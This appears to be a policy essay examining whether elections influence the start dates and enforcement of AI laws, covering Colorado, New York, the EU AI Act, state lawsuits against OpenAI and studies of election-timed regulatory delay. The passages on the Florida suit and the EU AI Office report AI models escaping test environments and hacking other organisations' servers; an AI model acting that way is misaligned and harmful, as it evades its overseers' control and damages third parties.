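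The accord of 29 September, which Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, fits Schulze's pattern of soft measures before elections better than anything else in the record. Its one-page text calls for four layers of safety controls at AI companies but sets no penalties or timetable (Stan (2026), *'This is a start'*). The companies' commitments include internal and external reviews of their technology (Scripps News (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Five weeks before the election, the accord gave Republican candidates something to point to when voters asked about AI, while placing little burden on the companies.

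But the idea came from industry. The week before, Zuckerberg discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then circulated a draft. Senators had been negotiating a binding safety bill earlier that month, so companies had their own reason to offer a voluntary alternative quickly. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, yet neither company signed. Both election timing and lobbying favored a quick voluntary accord, and the reporting doesn't show how much each contributed.

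The election's result had a clearer effect than its approach. On 6 November, three days after the Democrats' victories, the White House called off a technology panel that included Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia (Rowe (2026), in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*). The cancellation suggests that the president's staff thought being seen with AI executives had become a liability, though it did not itself regulate anyone.

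### The framework nobody could read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the testing framework, and they finished it by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

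Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed very little. By early November the administration was refusing to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

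An administration could have an electoral reason for this secrecy. Trump was telling voters that AI needed no regulation while his officials ran a system for examining new models, and publishing the details would have drawn attention to the contradiction. Publication might also have annoyed the industry's donors if the tests were strict, or voters worried about AI if the tests were weak.

Security concerns explain the secrecy at least as well as the election does. The order required a classified test of hacking ability, and publishing the thresholds might help attackers or let developers design models to stay just below them. The secrecy also started well before the campaign's final months. By 10 June the administration had reportedly told the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models to stop publishing reports on their capabilities (Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly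 halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). But security doesn't explain why officials didn't announce when the framework would come into use, which they could have done without revealing how the tests work.

The White House's actions after the midterms could help distinguish these motives. Once the election is over, officials would have less reason to hide the framework from voters but just as much reason to protect a classified test. If the White House publishes the general terms during the winter without a new court order, that would be evidence that it delayed them because of the election. If it keeps them secret well into 2027, the election probably had little to do with the secrecy.

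## Start dates that fall after an election

A government that wants credit for an AI safety law but fears its costs can pass it during the campaign and set a start date after the election. Supporters thank the incumbent when the law is signed, and most companies have little to complain about until their duties begin.

The decision rule for a governor in a close race gives an idea of how much this helps. Suppose the governor who put off the unpopular rule, at a total of −1.4, signs it before the election instead but has it start in January. Staying with invented numbers, the gain might slip from 0.4 points to 0.3, because a promise impresses voters less than a working rule, while the loss might fall from 1 to 0.1. The rule prevents no harm before the election, so that part of the sum is zero, and the total is

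100 × 0.04 × (0.3 − 0.1) + 0 = 0.8.

If the governor signs the law before the election, its duties begin about when they would have begun anyway, but nobody has to pass it afterward, when a new governor might not want it.

A late start can also make things worse. The popular rule in the same example had a total of 1.8 with an immediate start. If a January start cuts its gain from 1.2 points to 0.9 and its loss from 1 to 0.1, the total rises to 3.2. The governor then prefers to wait, and the public goes without protection it could have had during the campaign.

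Setting a law's start date after an election delays the law's effects on prices and jobs until after the vote, but it doesn't protect politicians from hostile super PACs. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's co-sponsor, faced attack advertisements while the act's duties were still months from taking effect.

A start date after an election gives opponents time to change the law, and a new date is much easier to agree on than new duties.

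### Colorado's law that never started

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, on 17 May 2024. The act would require companies that built or used AI to help decide on jobs, housing, loans, insurance or health care to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It was therefore more like the EU's high-risk rules than the frontier laws of California or New York. The companies' duties were to begin on 1 February 2026, nine months before the state's next election for governor.

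When Polis signed the bill "with reservations", he urged industry leaders and others to use the 20 months before the start date to "fine tune the provisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

Legislators couldn't agree on a rewrite in their regular 2025 session, or in a special session that Polis called in August partly for this purpose. They agreed instead to postpone the law, with a bill they introduced on 25 August and Polis signed on 28 August, according to Plural's *SB 25B-004* (2025). Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that Polis was concerned about the high cost to businesses and to state and local governments.

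The new date, 30 June 2026, was also the day of Colorado's primary elections. Legislators seem to have wanted one more regular session to reach a deal. If they had wanted to keep the law's costs away from voters, they would hardly have moved its start from February to the middle of an election year.

They did not have a bill until that session was almost over. A working group that included legislators and the offices of the governor and the attorney general published a proposal on 17 March. On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have enforced the law, arguing that it violated developers' freedom of speech. Two weeks later the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and argued that the law would make developers discriminate by race and sex. The department was following a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge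 state AI laws (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). Its intervention was the Trump administration's first move in court against a state's power to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department then jointly asked the court to pause the case because legislators might soon replace the law. The judge agreed on 27 April. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) gives xAI 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules to ask for an injunction, an order blocking the law. Weiser may not investigate or penalise any violation that happens up to 14 days after the judge rules on that request. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session.

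The date from which companies can be punished may matter more than the law's official start date. If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI has until 28 January to file its request. If it files that day and the judge takes two months, companies can't be punished for anything they did before 11 April 2027, even though the law will have been in force for more than three months.

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and passed it on 9 May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* starts the duties on 1 January 2027 and requires the attorney general to adopt rules by that date.

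The amendment removed most of the law's preventive duties. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the original law, these were the duty of care, risk management programmes, impact assessments, and reports to the attorney general. Companies must still tell people when AI plays a material part in such a decision. If the outcome is bad for the person, the company must explain the AI's role within 30 days, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

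Duball reports in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* that Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who wrote both laws, told Colorado Public Radio he was not happy with the narrower scope. Colorado had spent two years preparing for the duties in his first law by the time it was due to take effect, but no company ever had to meet them.

### Whether Colorado's election mattered

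Term limits barred Polis from running again in 2026, so fear of losing re-election can't explain his part in this. He had openly objected to the law since the day he signed it. EPIC notes that he supported a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which most Democrats opposed. In the decision rule, R was zero or close to it, and he thought the law did more harm than good.

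The whole Colorado House and about half of the Senate were up for election in November, and a January start meant that no local employer would complain about the new duties during the campaign. But the narrower law had sponsors from both parties and gave employers much less to complain about than the old one.

Weiser was running for governor. Agreeing not to enforce the law could not have helped him in the Democratic primary against Senator Michael Bennet, because the law was not due to start until the day of that vote. It might have helped in the general election, though he needed little help. The Colorado Sun (2026) predicted his victory in June, noting that Republicans had not won a statewide race since 2016, and he won easily in November (Paul, 2026, *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx*).

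Four weeks before the election, Weiser published draft rules that kept the January date. In a cover letter, he promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this promise would not bind later decisions, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. The objection has some force, because Weiser will be governor for most of 2027 and someone else will be attorney general. Colorado's legislators can't easily grant the request, since their next regular session begins after the start date.

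### Europe's postponement, with no European election in sight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also had start dates spread over several years. The duties on high-risk systems such as hiring software were to begin on 2 August 2026. For systems built into products that already had safety rules, such as medical devices or lifts, the duties were to begin on 2 August 2027.

The European Commission proposed to postpone both deadlines on 19 November 2025, and negotiators from the Parliament and the Council agreed on a deal on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline. The duties on high-risk systems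 now begin on 2 December 2027, and those on products on 2 August 2028.

The preamble to the amendment gives the late technical standards as a reason for the change. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from Denmark's national standards body, Danish Standards, gives the same reason, as do most law firms.

The Commission had first proposed that the duties begin once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 only as outer limits. Legislators preferred fixed dates, which remove the Commission's discretion over timing. The Commission's version would have dealt better with late standards, because companies would have had to comply as soon as they could. But it would also have let the Commission choose when the duties began, and companies could not have planned for the date.

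The shortage of standards was not the only motive for the amendment. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), calls the amendment a step towards "a more competitive European Union" and places it in a wider campaign to cut paperwork for business. Legislators also permanently took machinery out of the act's direct reach and narrowed the definition of a safety component, which a temporary shortage of standards can't explain.

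The postponement can also exempt some systems permanently. Companies that put a high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027 will have to meet the new duties only if they substantially modify it afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A recruitment program that a private company starts selling in October 2027 and never substantially changes may never have to comply.

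The amendment neither suspended nor deferred the duties on providers of general-purpose models, according to Steptoe. These duties, which matter most for frontier AI, had applied since August 2025. Legislators also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It applied from 2 December 2026, just over four months after the amendment came into force. The Parliament, not the Commission, proposed the ban, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). Legislators gave companies until the same day to make AI-generated content from systems already on the market detectable by machine, two months less than the Commission had wanted.

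An electoral theory would predict this order, with a popular ban first and expensive duties later, but not the delay, which moves the duties closer to the next European Parliament election in June 2029. The main high-risk duties were going to start 34 months before that vote and will now start 18 months before it. The product duties moved from 22 months before it to 10. Members of the Parliament who wanted to protect themselves from angry manufacturers in 2029 would have kept the earlier dates.

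A simpler explanation for the order is that a ban on "nudifier" apps needs no technical standard, and few companies will publicly defend selling them. European legislators put this popular measure first with no election near, so American legislators who do the same before an election may also have reasons unrelated to the election.

National elections complicate this a little. France, Italy, Spain and Poland all have a say in the Council, and most or all of their national votes due in 2027 should be over before 2 December. Under the old date, employers in those countries would have been adjusting to the high-risk rules during the campaigns. But the EU has 27 member states, so almost any 16-month delay would move a law past several national elections. Showing that elections influenced the new date would take evidence that one of those four governments pushed for it, and the published reasons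 for the delay don't mention the elections.

### Dates in other places

New York is the best American case for the idea that elections influence start dates. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, so it would have started in March 2026. Under the amendments she had negotiated, the duties begin on 1 January 2027, eight weeks after an election in which she was a candidate.

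She had another reason to choose a later date. The amendments created a new office to run the law, and officials could hardly have staffed it by March. The late start also probably hid little from voters, because the law costs the largest companies little and a March start was unlikely to cause visible job losses or higher prices by November.

In Illinois, most new laws start on 1 January unless legislators choose another date. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and its first duties begin on 1 January 2027. The most demanding, a yearly independent audit, starts in 2028. Legislators didn't need that extra year to put the audit after the November 2026 election, since a 2027 start would already have done so.

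California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it and ten months before the state elected his successor. California's privacy regulator, whose board is appointed, finished rules on automated decisions in September 2025. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that these rules partly overlap with Colorado's law and take effect on the same day in 2027.

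Connecticut employers have had to disclose since 1 October 2026 whether AI played a part in mass layoffs, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The rule took effect a month before the state elected a governor, and it concerns jobs, the part of AI policy that voters worry about most readily. It may well be popular, in which case the theory predicts an early start.

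South Korea kept its start date but postponed the penalties. Its AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. The science ministry said it would not impose fines for at least a year, to give companies time to adapt. Local elections on 3 June 2026 fell within that grace period. However, any one-year grace period that starts in January would include a June election. The maximum fine is also only 30 million won (about $20,000), so a few fines would have been unlikely to affect the vote.

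### The dates together

| Measure | Signed or adopted | Original start | Current start | Nearest election | Stated reason or basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act and its replacement | May 2024, replaced May 2026 | 1 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 (interim date 30 June 2026) | November 2026, 2 months earlier | Cost to businesses and public bodies |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | November 2026, 2 months earlier | Part of amendments agreed with the governor |
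| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Unchanged | November 2026, 2 months earlier | State's usual date |
| California automated-decision rules | September 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Unchanged | November 2026, 2 months earlier | Time to comply |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Unchanged | November 2026, 10 months later | State's usual date |
| Connecticut AI law | 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Unchanged | November 2026, 1 month later | State's usual date |
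| EU general-purpose model duties | 2024 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | June 2024, 14 months earlier | Staggered start |
| EU high-risk systems | 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | June 2029, 18 months later | Late technical standards |
| EU high-risk products | 2024 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | June 2029, 10 months later | Late technical standards |
| EU ban on intimate deepfakes | July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Unchanged | June 2024 and June 2029, 30 months either way | Protection of fundamental rights |
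| South Korea AI Basic Act | December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | Unchanged, but no fines for at least a year | June 2026, 4 months later | Time for companies to adapt |

Four of the six American measures start within three months after a governor's election. None of the others do.

### Could this be chance?

Suppose that legislators scattered start dates at random. Governors in these states serve 48 months, so any one date would have a 3 in 48 chance, or 1 in 16, of falling in the three months after an election. If p is that chance, the probability that at least four of six dates fall there is

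15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶,

which comes to about 1 in 5,000. This looks like strong evidence that politicians time start dates around elections.

But legislators often choose 1 January as a start date, and one 1 January in four comes just after a governor's election. If every law started on that day, p would be 1/4, and we would expect one or two of the six to start just after an election by chance. The probability of four or more would rise to about 4 percent.

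Even that figure exaggerates the evidence, because the formula treats the six dates as independent. All five states elected their governors on the same day, and legislators and regulators settled all the current dates between September 2025 and July 2026. A law written in the first half of 2026 to start on the next 1 January would have taken effect just after the election. The same laws written a year later would have started in January 2028, fourteen months after the vote.

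A fairer test is to predict each start date from the day of signing, using the first 1 January that leaves companies at least two months to prepare. This rule uses no information about elections, and it correctly predicts January 2026 for SB 53 and January 2027 for the Colorado replacement, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It fails for the California regulator's rules, which started a year later than predicted, and for Connecticut, where legislators customarily use 1 October.

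The habit of starting laws in January doesn't justify every such date, since a politician who wants a law to start after an election can use the habit as an excuse. Illinois legislators had no choice of date. Colorado legislators did choose January, since many laws from the same session took effect on 12 August 2026, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). But they had a good reason, because the attorney general could not have finished his rules for the AI law by August. He held a hearing on the draft rules on 26 October.

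Changed start dates are more informative than original ones, because someone had to decide that the old date was wrong. The American record has three such changes, two in Colorado and one in New York. Colorado's first postponement moved the start closer to the November election. Its second postponement and New York's both moved the start past the election. The EU's amendment moved two dates closer to the next European election. Only New York's change involved an incumbent who was running again and had negotiated the law herself, but she also had a practical reason for delay, because she needed time to set up an office.

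The evidence that elections have shifted the start dates of AI laws consists of one plausible case in New York and a weaker one in Colorado. Two cases are too few to measure an effect, and even a large one could easily go undetected. Congress may soon provide a cleaner test. If it passed the SAFE AI Act in April 2027 and kept the draft's 18-month delay, most of the duties would begin in October 2028, weeks before a presidential election. If Congress later voted to move them to mid-November, neither late standards nor a preference for 1 January start dates would explain the change.

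## Enforcement before elections

Once a law's duties take effect, an official has to decide when to act against companies that fail to meet them. Enforcement is the easiest stage to delay, because one official can leave a case alone and laws rarely set deadlines for investigations. The regulator can explain a delay by saying that staff are still gathering evidence, which is often true.

An official may also look better by waiting. Voters learn from an enforcement case that something went wrong while the official was in charge. If the regulator closes a business, its owners, employees and customers suffer immediately.

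Delays in enforcement before elections are hard to measure, because a low number of cases may just mean that companies behaved well. Researchers need an independent sign of how many cases there should have been. Insurers and banks file accounts that show how close they are to failing whether or not a regulator steps in, so the best evidence on these delays comes from finance.

### Failing insurers

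American states, not the federal government, supervise insurance companies. Each state's insurance commissioner watches the finances of the insurers based there and can take over one that may be unable to pay claims. The home state gets most of an insurer's jobs, but every state where it sells policies shares the losses if it fails, so commissioners have a reason to be patient with a troubled insurer even when no election is near.

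Leverty and Grace (2018), in *Do elections delay regulatory action?*, followed about 3,200 property and liability insurers from 1989 to 2011. During that time, the states held 300 elections for insurance commissioner, or for governor where the governor appoints the commissioner. Insurers in states with no upcoming election were the comparison group. The probability of a regulator intervening fell by 78 percent in the year before an election.

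Leverty and Grace used hazard analysis, a method for studying how long something lasts. It estimates the chance that a regulator will step in during the next year at an insurer where none has so far. The method suits a study of delay because it records when each closure happened. In a simple count of failures, an insurer closed in October would look the same as an equally weak one that stayed open until December.

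*The Financial Hazards of Failure to Act* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2018) reports 260 interventions in 37,830 yearly observations of insurers, or about seven a year for every 1,000 insurers. A 78 percent fall would leave one or two per 1,000.

Leverty and Grace controlled for the financial ratios that regulators use to spot weak insurers, for lasting differences between states, and for national changes from year to year. They also checked whether regulators were too busy in election years. The number of staff who monitor insurers' finances and the number of routine examinations did not change with the electoral calendar. But the number of extra examinations that commissioners request did follow a strong electoral cycle, even though the number of insurers that qualified for one did not. A staff shortage should have affected routine examinations too, so this is good evidence that commissioners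 were choosing when to examine insurers closely.

In Leverty and Grace's 2013 draft of the study, interventions fell by 84 percent before elections decided by less than about five points, and by 49 percent before other elections. This fits the decision rule for governors, in which delay helps a governor most when a few votes could change the result. Elected commissioners also delayed more than appointed ones.

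### How far to trust the 78 percent

The raw numbers are much less dramatic. The draft counts 21 interventions in the six months before elections and 43 in the six months after, which looks like a clear case of officials waiting for the vote. But most of these elections take place in November, and insurers file their annual accounts early in the year, so regulators find the most trouble in winter and spring. Sorting the draft's counts by season gives a different picture:

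| | November to May | May to November |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the election | 36 | 21 |
| Year after the election | 43 | 23 |

Interventions were only slightly less common before elections than in the same season afterwards. Over the full year on each side, there were 57 before and 66 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Leverty and Grace tested for seasonal effects by randomly assigning each state another state's electoral calendar and rerunning the analysis, 1,000 times. The fake calendars kept the November elections but removed any real link between a state's vote and its regulator. The estimated effect of an approaching election was −1.73 with the real calendar. With the fake ones it averaged −0.12, and only 1 percent of the estimates were below −0.88. Seasonal effects alone therefore can't explain the result.

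The gap between the raw counts and the 78 percent must come from the statistical adjustments, which could be revealing a delay that the raw counts hide. Two-thirds of the states hold the relevant election in midterm years, so a national wave of insurer failures just before a midterm would raise the number of interventions before elections, even if regulators were holding some back. But an estimate that depends so heavily on adjustments could also be too large. It ranged from 51 to 71 percent in the draft, depending on the method, and was 78 percent in the published study. Given the evidence on examinations, the delay is probably real, but its size is much less certain.

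### What the delay costs

In the draft, Leverty and Grace estimated that waiting until after an election added 36 to 40 cents per dollar of the insurer's assets to the cost of a failure. For an average insurer, with $92 million in assets, the lower figure comes to $33 million. Healthy insurers pay most of this through state guarantee funds and pass it on to their customers and to taxpayers. Grace told Temple University's Fox School that delay adds to the cost because an insurer that stays open for another six months keeps paying its managers and staff with money it will need for claims.

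In the published study, Leverty and Grace call the evidence on cost only suggestive. Regulators don't reveal which insurers they are worried about, so Leverty and Grace had to guess. They assumed that a regulator already knew about a problem if their model gave the insurer at least a 2.3 percent chance of intervention before the election. Many insurers above that threshold were probably not in serious trouble, and some of those that regulators closed after the vote may have only just begun to fail.

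### Failing banks

*The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005) studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or cancel its licence before an election than after one.

Liu and Ngo (2013), in *Elections, Political Competition and Bank Failure*, asked whether this also happens in the United States, where laws fix election dates. They followed 22,230 banks from 1976 to 2010, of which 1,966 failed. State-licensed banks were about 45 percent less likely to fail in the year before their state elected a governor. Federally licensed banks showed no significant change, as one would expect if the governors' elections were the cause.

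Between 1934 and 2012, almost as many banks failed in the year before a governor's election (941) as in the year after (963). But many of the failures before elections came during two national crises, in 1986–1992 and 2007–2010. Outside those crises, 236 banks failed in the year before an election and 386 in the year after. Liu and Ngo argue that in a crisis, a governor can blame a failure on national troubles and so has less need to postpone it. Their 45 percent estimate includes the crisis years, but it is statistically significant only when they also control for the condition of each state's economy.

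Outside the crises, 154 banks closed for good in the year before an election and 339 in the year after. But the federal deposit insurer helped failing banks keep their licences more often before elections, 82 times in the year before and 47 in the year after. Governors don't control the insurer, so Liu and Ngo can't show how governors would have arranged these rescues. If officials do replace closures with rescues near elections, an AI regulator could do something similar by negotiating a private agreement with a company instead of issuing a public order.

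All of the pre-election fall in bank failures came from states where the governor's party also controlled both chambers of the legislature. Failures there fell by about 43 percent, compared with an average of about 20 percent across all states in the same kind of statistical model. Liu and Ngo suggest that a strong opposition makes interference riskier. Unlike Leverty and Grace, they found no significant difference between close and one-sided elections.

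Politicians can also delay a closure when no election is near. In January 2009 the deposit insurer tried to seize AmTrust, a savings bank in Cleveland. A congressman and the city's mayor got the Treasury and the White House to stop the seizure, and the bank stayed open for another 11 months. It lost $667 million of its capital in the year before it closed, and its failure cost the insurance fund $2 billion.

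### Leniency towards drivers and polluters

Sheriffs have a more direct reason to hold back, because the people they fine can vote against them. *Playing politics with traffic fines* (Su and Buerger, 2025) found that revenue per resident from traffic fines in 57 California counties between 2003 and 2020 was 9 percent lower in sheriff election years. The drop was larger when the race was competitive, and revenue recovered right after the election.

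Most California counties elect their sheriffs in the same years, so other counties can't serve as a comparison group as other states did for insurers. Sheriffs' offices may also lose experienced deputies around elections, which would reduce fines even if no one were trying to please drivers. The quick recovery and the larger effect in close races still fit an electoral motive better than a staffing problem.

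Regulators may also be more lenient in electorally important places, whatever the date. *The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulations* (Gulen and Myers, 2024) compared similar facilities on either side of the borders between presidential battleground states and other states. Regulators were less likely to find Clean Water Act violations at the facilities in battleground states, partly because those facilities' permits allowed more pollution. A study that only compared election years with other years would miss favours that continue throughout the term, and so could understate how much elections affect enforcement.

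### Cases that officials bring sooner

Officials can also hurry a case that makes them look good. The clearest evidence concerns the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a 1977 American law that bans companies from bribing foreign officials. *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement* (Cohen and Li, 2021) studied 8,677 international companies from 1985 to 2017. In the year before a Senate election, foreign companies with operations in the state were 23 percent more likely to face an enforcement action. The likelihood did not rise for American companies there.

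Federal prosecutors and the securities regulator have considerable freedom to choose when they bring a case, because on average eight years pass between a bribe and the enforcement action. The cases they brought against foreign companies just before elections also seem to have been weaker. Fewer reached court, more ended in plea agreements, and the penalties were smaller relative to the bribes.

Prosecutors were also more likely to act against foreign companies that competed with American ones and employed few people in the state. Each additional case brought more news coverage and raised the vote for the senator's party by 2.2 percent of its average, which would be just over one point if the average were 50 percent. Senators don't bring these cases themselves, so Cohen and Li infer their influence from the pattern. Part of their evidence is that enforcement rose further in a state whose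 senator chaired the committee that oversees the Justice Department, and that department brought the extra cases.

Elected insurance commissioners also took more action on behalf of consumers after storms and other natural disasters when they were close to an election, according to *How the Unorganized Mass Public (Sometimes) Gets Represented in Regulatory Politics*. Making insurers treat storm victims well is popular, while announcing that a local insurer has failed can embarrass a commissioner.

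These studies suggest that the effect of an election depends on whom the action would hurt. Officials hold back when a case would expose a problem that voters may blame on them, or when it would cost voters money. They move faster when the target is an unpopular outsider. An AI company based in San Francisco is an outsider in most states, where most voters already distrust AI executives.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

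Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, 22 weeks before the midterms. He had already been investigating the company and had widened the investigation to possible crimes (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). He sued under consumer protection law and sought to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Tech Times, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

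On 28 September, five weeks before the election, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction. The injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep children off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

Florida voters choose their attorney general in midterm years. Stopping a company from building models is about as expensive as a safety measure can be, but the costs would fall mainly on a company and investors outside the state. A judge would also have to grant the request, so Uthmeier could take credit for asking without being responsible for the result. He may therefore have less reason to wait until after the election than the expense would suggest.

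Uthmeier had another reason to act in September. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that he cited a series of incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their limits, hacked other organisations' servers and entered government websites. OpenAI did not disclose the attack on Hugging Face until July, after he had filed the original suit.

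Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, less than three weeks before the midterms. They accused it of endangering children and misleading users about ChatGPT's safety, and some asked courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that the models' aims matched human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

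Six of the eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas and Nebraska) elect their attorneys general in midterm years. Montana and West Virginia do so in presidential years, so their attorneys general did not face voters that November. This split could be due to chance, because about 30 of the 50 states were electing an attorney general. If eight states had joined at random, six or more would have been holding such an election about three times in ten.

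The date of the suits is a better clue to electoral motives than the list of states. The attorneys general seem to have had some choice about when to file. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all their allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. If so, they could have sued in September or waited until December. The joint announcement in mid-October gave the six with elections that autumn the most publicity when it was most useful.

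Other events could also explain why they sued that autumn. In August, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children, which showed how much states could win in such a case. Attorneys general also bring such cases when few of them face an election. Forty-two of them joined the litigation against Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, two years before its next scheduled election.

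Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October were Republicans. The suits let them respond to Republican voters' worries about AI without asking Congress or their legislatures for a new law.

The states' suits resemble the bribery cases more than the insurer takeovers, because the target was an out-of-state company and the subject was popular. The resemblance doesn't prove that the attorneys general timed the suits to the election. The outcomes may be better evidence. Smaller penalties or more dismissals than in similar suits filed in years without elections would suggest that the attorneys general filed before they were ready. Even then, because the eight suits share many claims, their outcomes would count as little more than one piece of evidence.

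### The cases nobody would see

The attorneys general brought all of these suits under consumer protection statutes, which they can apply to almost any company, rather than under frontier AI laws. Evidence of the insurer pattern would have to come from how attorneys general handle reports under laws such as California's SB 53.

The public is unlikely to hear about a case that an attorney general holds back, so someone looking only at announced cases could conclude that elections speed up AI enforcement even if most officials were delaying it.

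Researchers also have no measure of how dangerous a model is or how badly a company has broken its safety framework. The insurer study was possible because Leverty and Grace could compare regulators' decisions with each insurer's accounts. If states published the dates and seriousness of incident reports after a delay of a few years, researchers could at least check whether attorneys general took longer over reports that arrived before an election.

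Phil Weiser's promise to focus at first on the worst violations of Colorado's AI law is the closest parallel so far to the insurer pattern. But the duties he would enforce had not yet begun, and he announced his approach publicly, which insurance commissioners who wait for an election do not do.

### Europe's first investigations

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the Commission's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October. Both companies had disclosed that models had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission asked them for more detail, including whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU.

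Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers attacks that happened during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat the attacks as a failure to assess risks.

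The targets are foreign companies, as in the bribery study, but the next European Parliament election is not until 2029, so the electoral calendar can't explain the timing. The Commission did not have its powers until August, and the legal dispute over research gives it a reason to be careful before opening a case.

The European investigations give a rough measure of how fast a regulator moves when it faces no election. If they open in December or January, five or six months will have passed since OpenAI disclosed the first attack. An American attorney general could reasonably take that long over a similar incident report, so a report received in July of an election year might not lead to a case until after the vote, even if nobody deliberately delayed it. Comparing how long the same office takes to act on similarly serious reports received in July of an election year and in July of the following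 year could reveal a deliberate delay.

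## Elected, appointed and independent regulators

Some officials who enforce AI safety laws are elected, and others answer to elected politicians. The European Commission's AI Office is further from voters than either group. If elections delay enforcement, giving it to officials whose jobs don't depend on elections should reduce the delay, but the public would then have less control over decisions that may cost it a lot of money.

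### The argument for distance from voters

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, compared officials who must seek re-election with officials who need not. Elections let the public remove bad officials and give the others a reason to behave well. Elections can also lead officials to neglect the interests of minorities and to pander, doing what is popular when they know something else would be better.

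Suppose a regulator's tests show that a popular chatbot is dangerous, while most of its users think it is harmless. If the regulator is up for election next month, voters will judge the decision before anyone can find out who was right, so leaving the chatbot on the market is safer for the regulator's career. An official with a secure job can act on the tests, but that security also protects officials who are lazy or misread the tests.

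Distance from voters therefore makes most sense for technical decisions, where voters can't easily tell which choice is right and learn only slowly whether it worked. Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini also argued in 2007 that appointed officials are better suited to technical policy. These officials want the respect of their profession and a good next job, so they have reason to care what other experts think of their work. Whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is a technical question.

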